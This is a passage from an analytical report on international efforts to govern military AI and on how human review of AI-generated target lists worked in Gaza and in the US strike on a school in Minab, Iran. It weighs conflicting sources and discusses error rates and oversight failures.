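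UN General Assembly Resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, was mainly procedural. It set up informal exchanges on military AI, and states held the first of these in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Most participants wanted a permanent UN process, and the most popular option was an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several states thought the group should focus on specific topics, such as measures to build confidence between armies or the design of responsible systems.

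The United States had voted against the resolution and stayed away from the exchanges. Russia had also voted against it, but attended and said it could accept a dialogue if decisions were by consensus and all the big powers took part. It suggested holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission. Just Security calls the suggestion perhaps mischievous, because American objections had just prevented that commission from meeting formally.

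Timing was another difficulty. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, was due to meet in October 2026, a month before a separate treaty conference would decide the future of talks on autonomous weapons. States that set up a new process in October might duplicate those talks, but waiting would lose time. Support in the Assembly for action on autonomous weapons is broad, with 163 states behind one resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But Just Security warned in July that a universal process on military AI as a whole might not come soon.

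UNIDIR has gone ahead with a smaller project. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR planned to open a forum on military AI in October and is drafting voluntary guidelines to help companies design systems that people can use in line with international law. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, told reporters that AI was entering so many military tasks that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". The centre that runs the forum has received funding from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, which had boycotted the June exchanges.

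### The conference on conventional weapons

In 2026, only the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons came close to producing binding rules. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In September its expert group agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Dutch government welcomed the agreement as a breakthrough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the text heavily watered down.

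The parties then met for a review conference from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to turn the work into a treaty. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal changed during the week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

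The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether it would be binding. The conference chair said they would draft it over the next two years. An earlier draft of the agreement contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which were removed after Russia reportedly objected to both.

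Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weaker result. Løvold and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia. According to Løvold, both countries spent the week weakening the text, and Russia made the final refusals. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) attributes the result to Russia.

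Even a strong mandate would have done little about decision-support software, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons. An army could comply with a treaty on those weapons while its officers rapidly approved a list of software-generated targets. To prevent that, negotiators would have to define human control carefully, and the agreed text doesn't require them to.

### Civilian AI law and its military exclusions

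The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more specific about the people who check a machine's output. It classes some uses of AI, such as deciding who receives public benefits, as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

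The Act is stricter still about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. These duties will be binding but do not apply yet.

None of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion, in Article 2, applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act may therefore require two people to confirm a face match against a civilian authority's watch list, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm a match that puts a person on a military target list. The preamble's reason for excluding military AI is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for it. However, as the talks in Geneva show, states have yet to agree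 on any specific rules for military AI under international law.

Dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, do not qualify for the military exemption because they are not used "exclusively" for military purposes. For example, a company that sells the same face-recognition software to a border agency and an army has to build in the oversight features that Article 14 requires. An army that bought the unmodified product would get those features too, but it could ignore the warnings and let one tired analyst confirm every match. The company could also make a separate military version without the features. If a relief agency later used that version in the EU, the Act would apply to the new use, and someone would have to check whether the software met the civilian rules.

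The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in 2024. The treaty requires states that ratify it to ensure adequate oversight of AI systems and assess the risks they pose to human rights. Its defence exclusion is broader than the EU's: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Because the exclusion depends on what an activity relates to, the treaty can cover software used in a health ministry but not the same software used in a defence ministry.

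The convention does not cover defence matters. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. It is somewhat unclear which rule applies when an intelligence agency's phone-data model feeds an air force's target list, though a government would probably call the work a defence matter.

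Both exclusions remove only the duties in these laws. Humanitarian law and human rights law still apply to the army, but neither has an equivalent of Article 14.

A more recent UN text follows the same pattern. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system but leaves out military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

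### Where states disagree

The positions of the three biggest military powers differ both from one another and from the majority view.

| | Autonomous weapons | Military AI in general | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most states | Nearly 100 want binding rules | Most of those at the June exchanges want a new UN process | The technology raises problems that existing rules don't settle |
| China | Publicly supports a binding instrument | Voted for resolution 80/58 and supports a new process | Wants rules made at the UN, but has a military advantage to protect |
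| Russia | Refused a mandate to "negotiate" | Voted against 80/58, but would accept talks by consensus | Existing law is sufficient, and all the big powers must take part |
| United States | Helped to weaken the mandate | Voted against 80/58 and boycotted the exchanges | Existing law is sufficient, and UN control of AI would violate national sovereignty |

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons disagree about how quickly to finish it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading a push to finish within a year. The larger group was willing to take until 2028.

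The legal disagreement is narrower than the diplomatic one. Nobody in these talks denies that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply when an army uses AI. One draft at the November conference proposed that the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Those who think existing law is sufficient can fairly point out that it already forbids an officer to attack a house without taking feasible steps to verify that it is a military target, even when software proposed it. Their opponents can reply that the law has never specified how long verification should take or what evidence it requires when software proposes hundreds of houses a day. For decision support, a text that only clarified this duty would therefore be a real gain, provided it specified the time and evidence required.

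Just Security observes that states with advanced military AI have seen how successful it can be on the battlefield and don't want limits on their own use of it. This includes China, despite its public support for a treaty.

Just Security suggests that the sponsors of a new UN process could attract the United States and Russia by requiring consensus, since each could then block whatever it disliked. The November conference shows the risk of this approach, because its consensus rule let a few states overrule a large majority. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. When talks under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, a group of willing states negotiated a ban outside it. More than 160 countries eventually joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

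## How was human review carried out on AI-assisted target lists in Gaza?

The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said they attacked 15,000 targets in the next 35 days, nearly 430 a day. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* puts the figure for the 2021 war at 1,500 targets in 11 days, or about 136 a day. AI helped to supply the extra targets. The IDF has described the rules for checking them, but intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, have described much less thorough checks.

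### From phone records to a strike

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines intercepted messages, satellite images and other data to suggest buildings and other structures for an analyst to look into. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day. The army's target categories included rocket launchers, tunnels, the homes of suspected fighters, and "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army hit power targets to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. By the IDF's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets.

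Lavender compares data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and gives nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score. Officers choose the score at which a person becomes a potential target. They can then enter that person's name into "Where's Daddy?" to learn when the person's phone reaches the family home.

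The evidence differs from system to system. The IDF has publicised the Gospel. Evidence for Lavender comes from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which an officer of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was Lavender or one built on the same technology. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but couldn't confirm any other technical details.

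### What the officers described

The main account of the reviews is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), in which the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people with little human oversight. He spoke to six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Four of them said the army had marked 37,000 people, most of them junior.

In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. Intelligence staff didn't know who most of the junior members were, so they used Lavender to identify them. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. They didn't have to find out why the software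 had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

The remaining check was whether the target was a man, because the armed wings were assumed to have no women and any woman on the list was therefore considered a mistake. An officer could usually tell by listening to the target's voice. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". At that rate, 60 checks take 20 minutes. An eight-hour shift spent only on these checks would allow eight minutes for each, so lack of time may not fully explain why the reviews were so short.

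B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would not catch these mistakes because the person now using the phone was also male.

The next step after the male check was an estimate of civilian harm. Two sources said that in the first weeks officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five, which made attacks difficult when whole families were home, and then rose again. For a few senior commanders, the army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. As the officers describe them, the Israeli limits, unlike the American casualty cut-off values, were themselves the approval for strikes on a whole category of people, with no assessment of each target's value.

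The sources also said the army preferred to attack junior suspects at home with unguided bombs, which could bring down the whole building, because precision weapons were expensive and in short supply. Hours could pass between the alert and the strike. In one case, a man was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved out before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. with two other families inside. For junior targets, the army reportedly dropped its usual practice of checking afterwards whom it had killed.

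Parts of the timeline are hard to fit together, so it is unclear how many strikes began with Lavender. The sweeping approval reportedly came about two weeks into the war, but one source said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two. Another said that it took some weeks more for the home-tracking list to include everyone Lavender had marked.

### What the 10 per cent measured

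Before the army gave its approval, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. If the same error rate applied to the full list of 37,000 people, 3,700 were on it by mistake. A post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, similarly infers that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

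If the sample had 300 people, sampling error would put the number of mistakes between about 2,400 and 5,000. A bigger problem is what the staff counted as correct. Hamas also ran a government, so a person could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as correctly identified.

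The threshold also changed. B. said that on days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower scores, and that commanders shouted for more targets. At times the lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 people pass the original threshold and 10 per cent of them are mistakes. If a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 30 per cent are mistakes, the list contains 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent. The original sample would still give an error rate of 10 per cent, so anyone who lowers the threshold needs a new sample.

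Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Unless those estimates were too low, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were either members of Islamic Jihad, which Lavender also covered, or listed by mistake.

### The military's reply

The IDF rejects this account. It told Abraham that its systems are auxiliary tools, that an analyst must independently examine every target, and that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack individually. In a longer statement to The Guardian for *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), it said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and it called unguided bombs standard weapons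 that its pilots use with great precision.

The IDF (2024) gave a fuller account of its procedures in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. A trained analyst examines the Gospel's suggestion and the sources behind it, then decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists, and staff must take feasible precautions and assess proportionality for each strike. The rules forbid attacks on whole categories of target without such an assessment.

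The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that appearing in it is never enough to make someone a target. It also says both tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who similarly describe the tools as only a very preliminary part of targeting.

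Some of the dispute is less direct than it looks, because the IDF mostly describes what its regulations require and the officers describe what they did. Both could be telling the truth. The officers' complaint is that the army attacked people whom nobody had confirmed as operatives, and this does not depend on Lavender having produced a list of confirmed operatives.

But the officers also say that the army authorised the shortcuts, which does contradict the IDF's account. The IDF denies that any system tries to predict who is a terrorist, but this is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, in which the speaker said the tool had found Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The speaker also stressed that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

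The evidence about how long reviews took is weaker. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer describing his own work. The Guardian's report doesn't confirm it independently, because Abraham had shared the same six officers' testimony with the newspaper. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the account.

### The quality of the data

Human Rights Watch examined the three systems above and a fourth tool, which the army used to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. This tool tracked more than a million mobile phones and coloured a map of 620 blocks by how many residents had left. Officers told journalists that the map influenced what the army did in each block and which weapons it used.

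A phone's connection to nearby towers gives only a rough location. Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza, the only power station had run out of fuel, and the bombing had damaged the telephone network. A phone with a flat battery disappears from the map while its owner is still in the house, so a commander could wrongly conclude that an area was nearly empty. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from such a system in the source code of the army's public evacuation website. The population figures were consistent with a census taken ten years earlier.

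The same problem affects estimates for single buildings. According to Just Security, officers started with the number of people who lived in a building before the war and assumed that they had left at the same rate as everyone else in the neighbourhood. If three quarters of the neighbourhood has left, a house where ten people lived is counted as holding 2.5. But families tend to stay or leave together, so a more realistic estimate is a one-in-four chance that all ten are at home, along with any relatives they have taken in. The estimate can therefore be accurate for the neighbourhood as a whole but wrong for almost every house. The army usually didn't watch the house to check how many people were inside.

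Human Rights Watch's main criticism of Lavender concerns "positive unlabelled learning", the method described in the lecture. Developers give the software examples of suspected militants and a large group of people whose status is unknown, and it picks out people in the second group who resemble those in the first. Human Rights Watch says this relies heavily on guesswork and reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian. "Guesswork" is a little harsh for a method whose results staff can check by sampling, as Unit 8200 reportedly did. The legal criticism holds if a score alone is enough for an attack, but not if analysts use it only as a starting point.

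"Where's Daddy?" tracks a phone as a proxy for a person, although people in a war often swap, lend and lose phones. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used any of the four tools, or what other intelligence it used with them. Its analysis therefore identifies risks without tying them to particular strikes. Human Rights Watch sent the army detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answers when it published the analysis that September.

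### What later reporting added

In December 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Most were anonymous, like Abraham's sources, so the two groups may overlap. The investigation found more variation in how targets were reviewed than Abraham did. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

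So there is some further evidence of the male-only check, but it was probably not the practice everywhere. The newspaper also reported that soldiers used facial recognition to match people photographed in their homes with Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that these people were still active in Hamas, which facial recognition can't establish.

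The reports senior commanders received didn't indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew. The IDF's procedure relies on an operational commander's judgement, and commanders can hardly allow for a tool's weaknesses if they don't know that anyone used it. For example, according to an internal audit, some Arabic-language software misinterpreted slang.

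The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate. Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, was less sure by then, calling AI a "game-changer" for pace but not for quality.

More recent publications mainly debate what the testimony means. Sylvia (2025) notes that outsiders still had no access to the systems, but concludes that the army used them to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* had reached a similar view earlier in the war. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Woodcock and the researcher Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like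 thousands of legally defensible decisions. In its updated account, the IDF maintains its denials.

### Software errors and policy choices

If the officers' account is accurate, the reviews of junior targets failed almost every condition of meaningful oversight. Hearing a male voice independently confirmed that the target was a man, but not that he was a militant. Reviewers knew that one name in ten was wrong, but this didn't help them find the wrong names, and one source said the army treated mistakes "statistically". Officers had to accept the software's output much like an order, and commanders wanted more targets. Without follow-up after strikes, nobody could learn whether the error rate had changed. The five-hour reviews in the Washington Post's account might well have met at least the time requirement for meaningful oversight.

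Some failures came from the software and its data. Lavender confused people who used the same phone or had similar patterns of communication, and the occupancy model counted some absent people as present and missed others who were there. These tools would have produced errors under any army's rules, although careful reviewers could have caught many of them.

The decisions to hunt junior members, bomb them at home, use unguided weapons, accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths and attack power targets were matters of policy, and better software would not have changed them. One officer gave the example of a house containing a Hamas member and ten civilians. If 100 strikes on such houses killed everyone inside and 10 per cent of the targets were misidentified, the 90 correct strikes would kill 900 civilians and the ten mistaken ones would kill 110, counting the misidentified men. Perfect identification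 would prevent only about 11 per cent of these civilian deaths. A rule against striking when more than five civilians were present would prevent all of them, provided that someone had counted the people in the house correctly.

The effects of the army's decisions and of the software are much harder to separate for the number of strikes. The army chose to target tens of thousands of junior members, but its analysts could not have found them by hand in a few weeks, so the policy depended on the software. The low threshold also involved both, since officers set it and the model determined who fell just above it. For any destroyed house, an investigator would need to know the score, the threshold that day, what the reviewer looked at, the civilian estimate and who was inside. The IDF has not published such records, and if the officers are right, it never collected information on who was inside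 for many junior targets.

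## What do the Minab school strike and a false ship report show about human review?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces had planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System. Officials have leaked a good deal about how the school became a target, so more is known about human review in this strike than in most of the bombing in Gaza. That spring, a chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components, and US officials caught the error shortly before troops were due to board.

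### What Maven does

Project Maven's first software marked objects in drone video, but the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, is a planning platform. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson traces the change to a colonel on the project who wanted a digital map of the whole battlefield with AI built in. Other parts of the US military already had such maps, and the idea was controversial within the Maven team.

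The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained Maven's use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of enemy positions. For a given target, it identified the American unit best placed to attack and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munition. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how a planner does much of this by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

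US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had much longer to study most of them, because officials had been developing targets in Iran for years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, which left reviewers with a far larger database to check.

The military had listed the building in Minab as a target long before the strike, and the published accounts don't describe software misreading a picture. Maven's record at recognising objects therefore has little to do with what happened. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, though the software may well have improved since.

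### What Claude did inside Maven

Reports conflict on how much of this work the language model Claude did. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that US forces used Anthropic's tools in the attack within hours of President Trump declaring that the government would stop using them, a ban that grew out of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about the same number of targets, so reports may have confused the two figures. AlterNet's *'Total embarrassment'* quotes a report that lists Claude among the tools used to generate target lists.

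heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that, contrary to widespread early reports, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites the New York Times for a narrower point, that planners did not necessarily use the Claude-powered part of Maven for this particular strike.

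The military has never described the division of labour in detail. Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare* reports that a spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg in March that AI tools help people "make smarter decisions faster" and don't make targeting decisions or replace humans. That fits either version, because software could propose every target on a list and still leave each decision to a person. There is good evidence that US forces used Claude in the campaign, but none of these reports links it to the choice of the school.

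### The strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the lower floor and girls on the upper. When the war began that morning, the staff announced that the school was closing and began calling parents. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, cites parents who said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, although the provincial governor gave a time of about 10:45. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal and a teacher moved some pupils to the prayer room, which the second missile hit.

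Later counts of the dead, at 156 or 157, are more reliable than the first ones because they are close to one another and come from work on individual names. In March, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 deaths. Many later articles, including CNN's, cite Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. That breakdown may be a misunderstanding, because the Minab prosecutor said in April that 168 had been the earlier count of all the dead, and lowered it to 156 after an investigation. The 156 were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars, which updated its count in October, names 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths.

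Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). But as of June the government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a neighbouring base.

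### How a school stayed on the target list

The base belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school building used to be part of it. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the Iranians fenced the building off, repainted it in bright colours and added playgrounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military, still labelled it a legitimate military target. According to the report that AlterNet quotes, after a site enters the database, analysts don't necessarily look at it again until planners consider a strike. The listing could therefore have been ten years out of date when it was used.

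In 2019, one analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them, but in a system that was not connected to the one used for targeting. The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report lists the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) says officials ignored the analyst's concerns, and asks why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off. How to prevent a repeat depends on whether officials ignored the concerns or missed them. If planners read the note and carried on, they failed to do their job, but if it never reached them, even a conscientious planner who relied on the official file could have made the same mistake. The office also asks what formal procedure an analyst has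 for raising a concern about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. If no such procedure exists, a note in the wrong system may have been the best the analyst could do.

In July CNN reported that commanders had bypassed other warnings, which appeared as messages in the military's databases and showed that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, in The New Arab, adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Common Dreams adds that they covered the intelligence behind the target list. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a follow-up for CNN, Cohen quotes two sources who said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start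 of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

According to CNN, these alerts were about the age of the intelligence and didn't mention a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, it would have given a commander no reason to worry about this entry in particular. That makes the decision easier to understand, but it also means commanders knew the problem was widespread and approved the strikes anyway.

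Fixing that problem might not have taken long. At half an hour per site, 63 analysts could have compared old and new satellite images of 1,000 targets in a single shift. The database held more sites than that, but the United States and Israel chose when the war began, so they could have allowed more time for checking. Checking a random sample, as Israeli intelligence reportedly did with Lavender, would have been quicker but would probably have missed the school. If the school was the only bad entry among 1,000, a sample of 50 had a 5 per cent chance of including it.

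The Pentagon had also reduced its civilian-protection staff before the war. The staff it cut might have insisted on a recheck or compared the target list with public maps of schools, but nobody has shown that they would have reached this entry in time.

### From "human error" to overreliance on Maven

In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI. Semafor reported that public information showed a school at the site and that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. But it argued that reviewers had little reason to doubt the area was military unless they compared current images with older ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

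CNN's July report undermined the more forgiving part of this account. It said the commanders' own databases had displayed warnings that the intelligence was out of date, which gave them reason to doubt it. The error still looked human, and the report reflected fairly well on the software because it had shown the warnings.

In September, Bloomberg reported that military investigators had found overreliance on Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

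The three accounts can all be true. The DIA's listing was wrong, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and people approved the recommendation without rechecking the listing. Which of these people call the cause depends mostly on what they think should have been different. Armies made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps and databases. Planners working without AI in 2026 could have copied the same wrong listing into a strike plan.

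However, they would have produced far fewer plans. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow. AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, it argues, but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. This fits what CNN's sources said about the rush for targets. A platform that makes database entries quick to use will let more old errors into plans unless the people who run it put more work into checking.

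Palantir is right that it didn't label the school a military target, but its defence is weaker on the platform's design. The design determines how easily a planner can see when a target was last checked, and whether a target with outdated intelligence can move forward without a fresh image. The Pentagon presumably had a say in these choices too, so any blame for them doesn't fall on Palantir alone.

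"Overreliance" is also hard to interpret while the investigation is secret. Planners may have skipped a required check because they trusted Maven's recommendation, or the new workflow may no longer have included that check. Better training and discipline would help in the first case, but the second would require changing the workflow.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since the military has consistently said that people decide. But we can't tell from his remark whether that person saw a current photograph or knew how old the listing was.

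EconoTimes also reports that the UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That is a weaker finding than a court's verdict, and it leaves open who should answer for the strike. The case that the United States breached its duty to take precautions looks strong, because comparing two satellite images was plainly feasible. According to the Asser Institute's analysis, the violation was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to argue that the planners had not at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

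### The unpublished investigation

After a notable strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three phases. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it did there. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said that the first two phases were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. One source attributed this to "damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

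A US official gave CNN another reason, saying that a separate investigation by a general from outside CENTCOM was meant to replace the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have. The general submitted findings in April. The official said CENTCOM then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This explanation is at least consistent with what is known about the listing and the note.

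CENTCOM also let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews for the investigation. Commanders who were still launching strikes against Iran could have used that material to avoid similar mistakes. The secrecy repeated part of the problem under investigation, since the error was caused partly by information that didn't reach the right people.

On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the findings to be released. By then the Associated Press (2026) had established that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school site. Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake might have been responsible, but also said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

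In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections. By that account, the Minab report had been nearly finished for months. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published it.

### More AI to check the intelligence

CENTCOM did not wait for publication to tighten its targeting rules and make more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Adding more AI is a reasonable response to this particular error, even though the error involved overreliance on an AI system. Analysts had no routine for rechecking old entries, and software can compare new satellite images of every listed site with old ones each month. It could detect changes such as a new wall, a new entrance and a playground.

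The checking software needs new images, public maps and the notes analysts have left in other systems, because checking against the target database alone would only confirm the DIA's label. Connecting those systems would have helped in 2019 as well, with or without AI.

Suppose such a tool checks a database of 5,000 sites, 100 of which have changed from military to civilian use. The software catches 95 of them but also raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of the other 4,900. Analysts then have 1,075 alerts to examine, of which about one in 11 is real. That is still far less work than examining all 5,000 sites. But after a few days of false alarms, analysts may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, and the five sites the software missed will seem to have been checked and confirmed as military.

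Before the Minab strike, the military's systems already warned commanders about stale intelligence, and the commanders went ahead. Better alerts alone won't change that. A rule that blocks a strike until someone confirms the target with recent evidence would do more, provided that a commander in a hurry can't waive it. Published accounts of CENTCOM's changes don't establish whether it has adopted such a rule.

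### The Chinese ship

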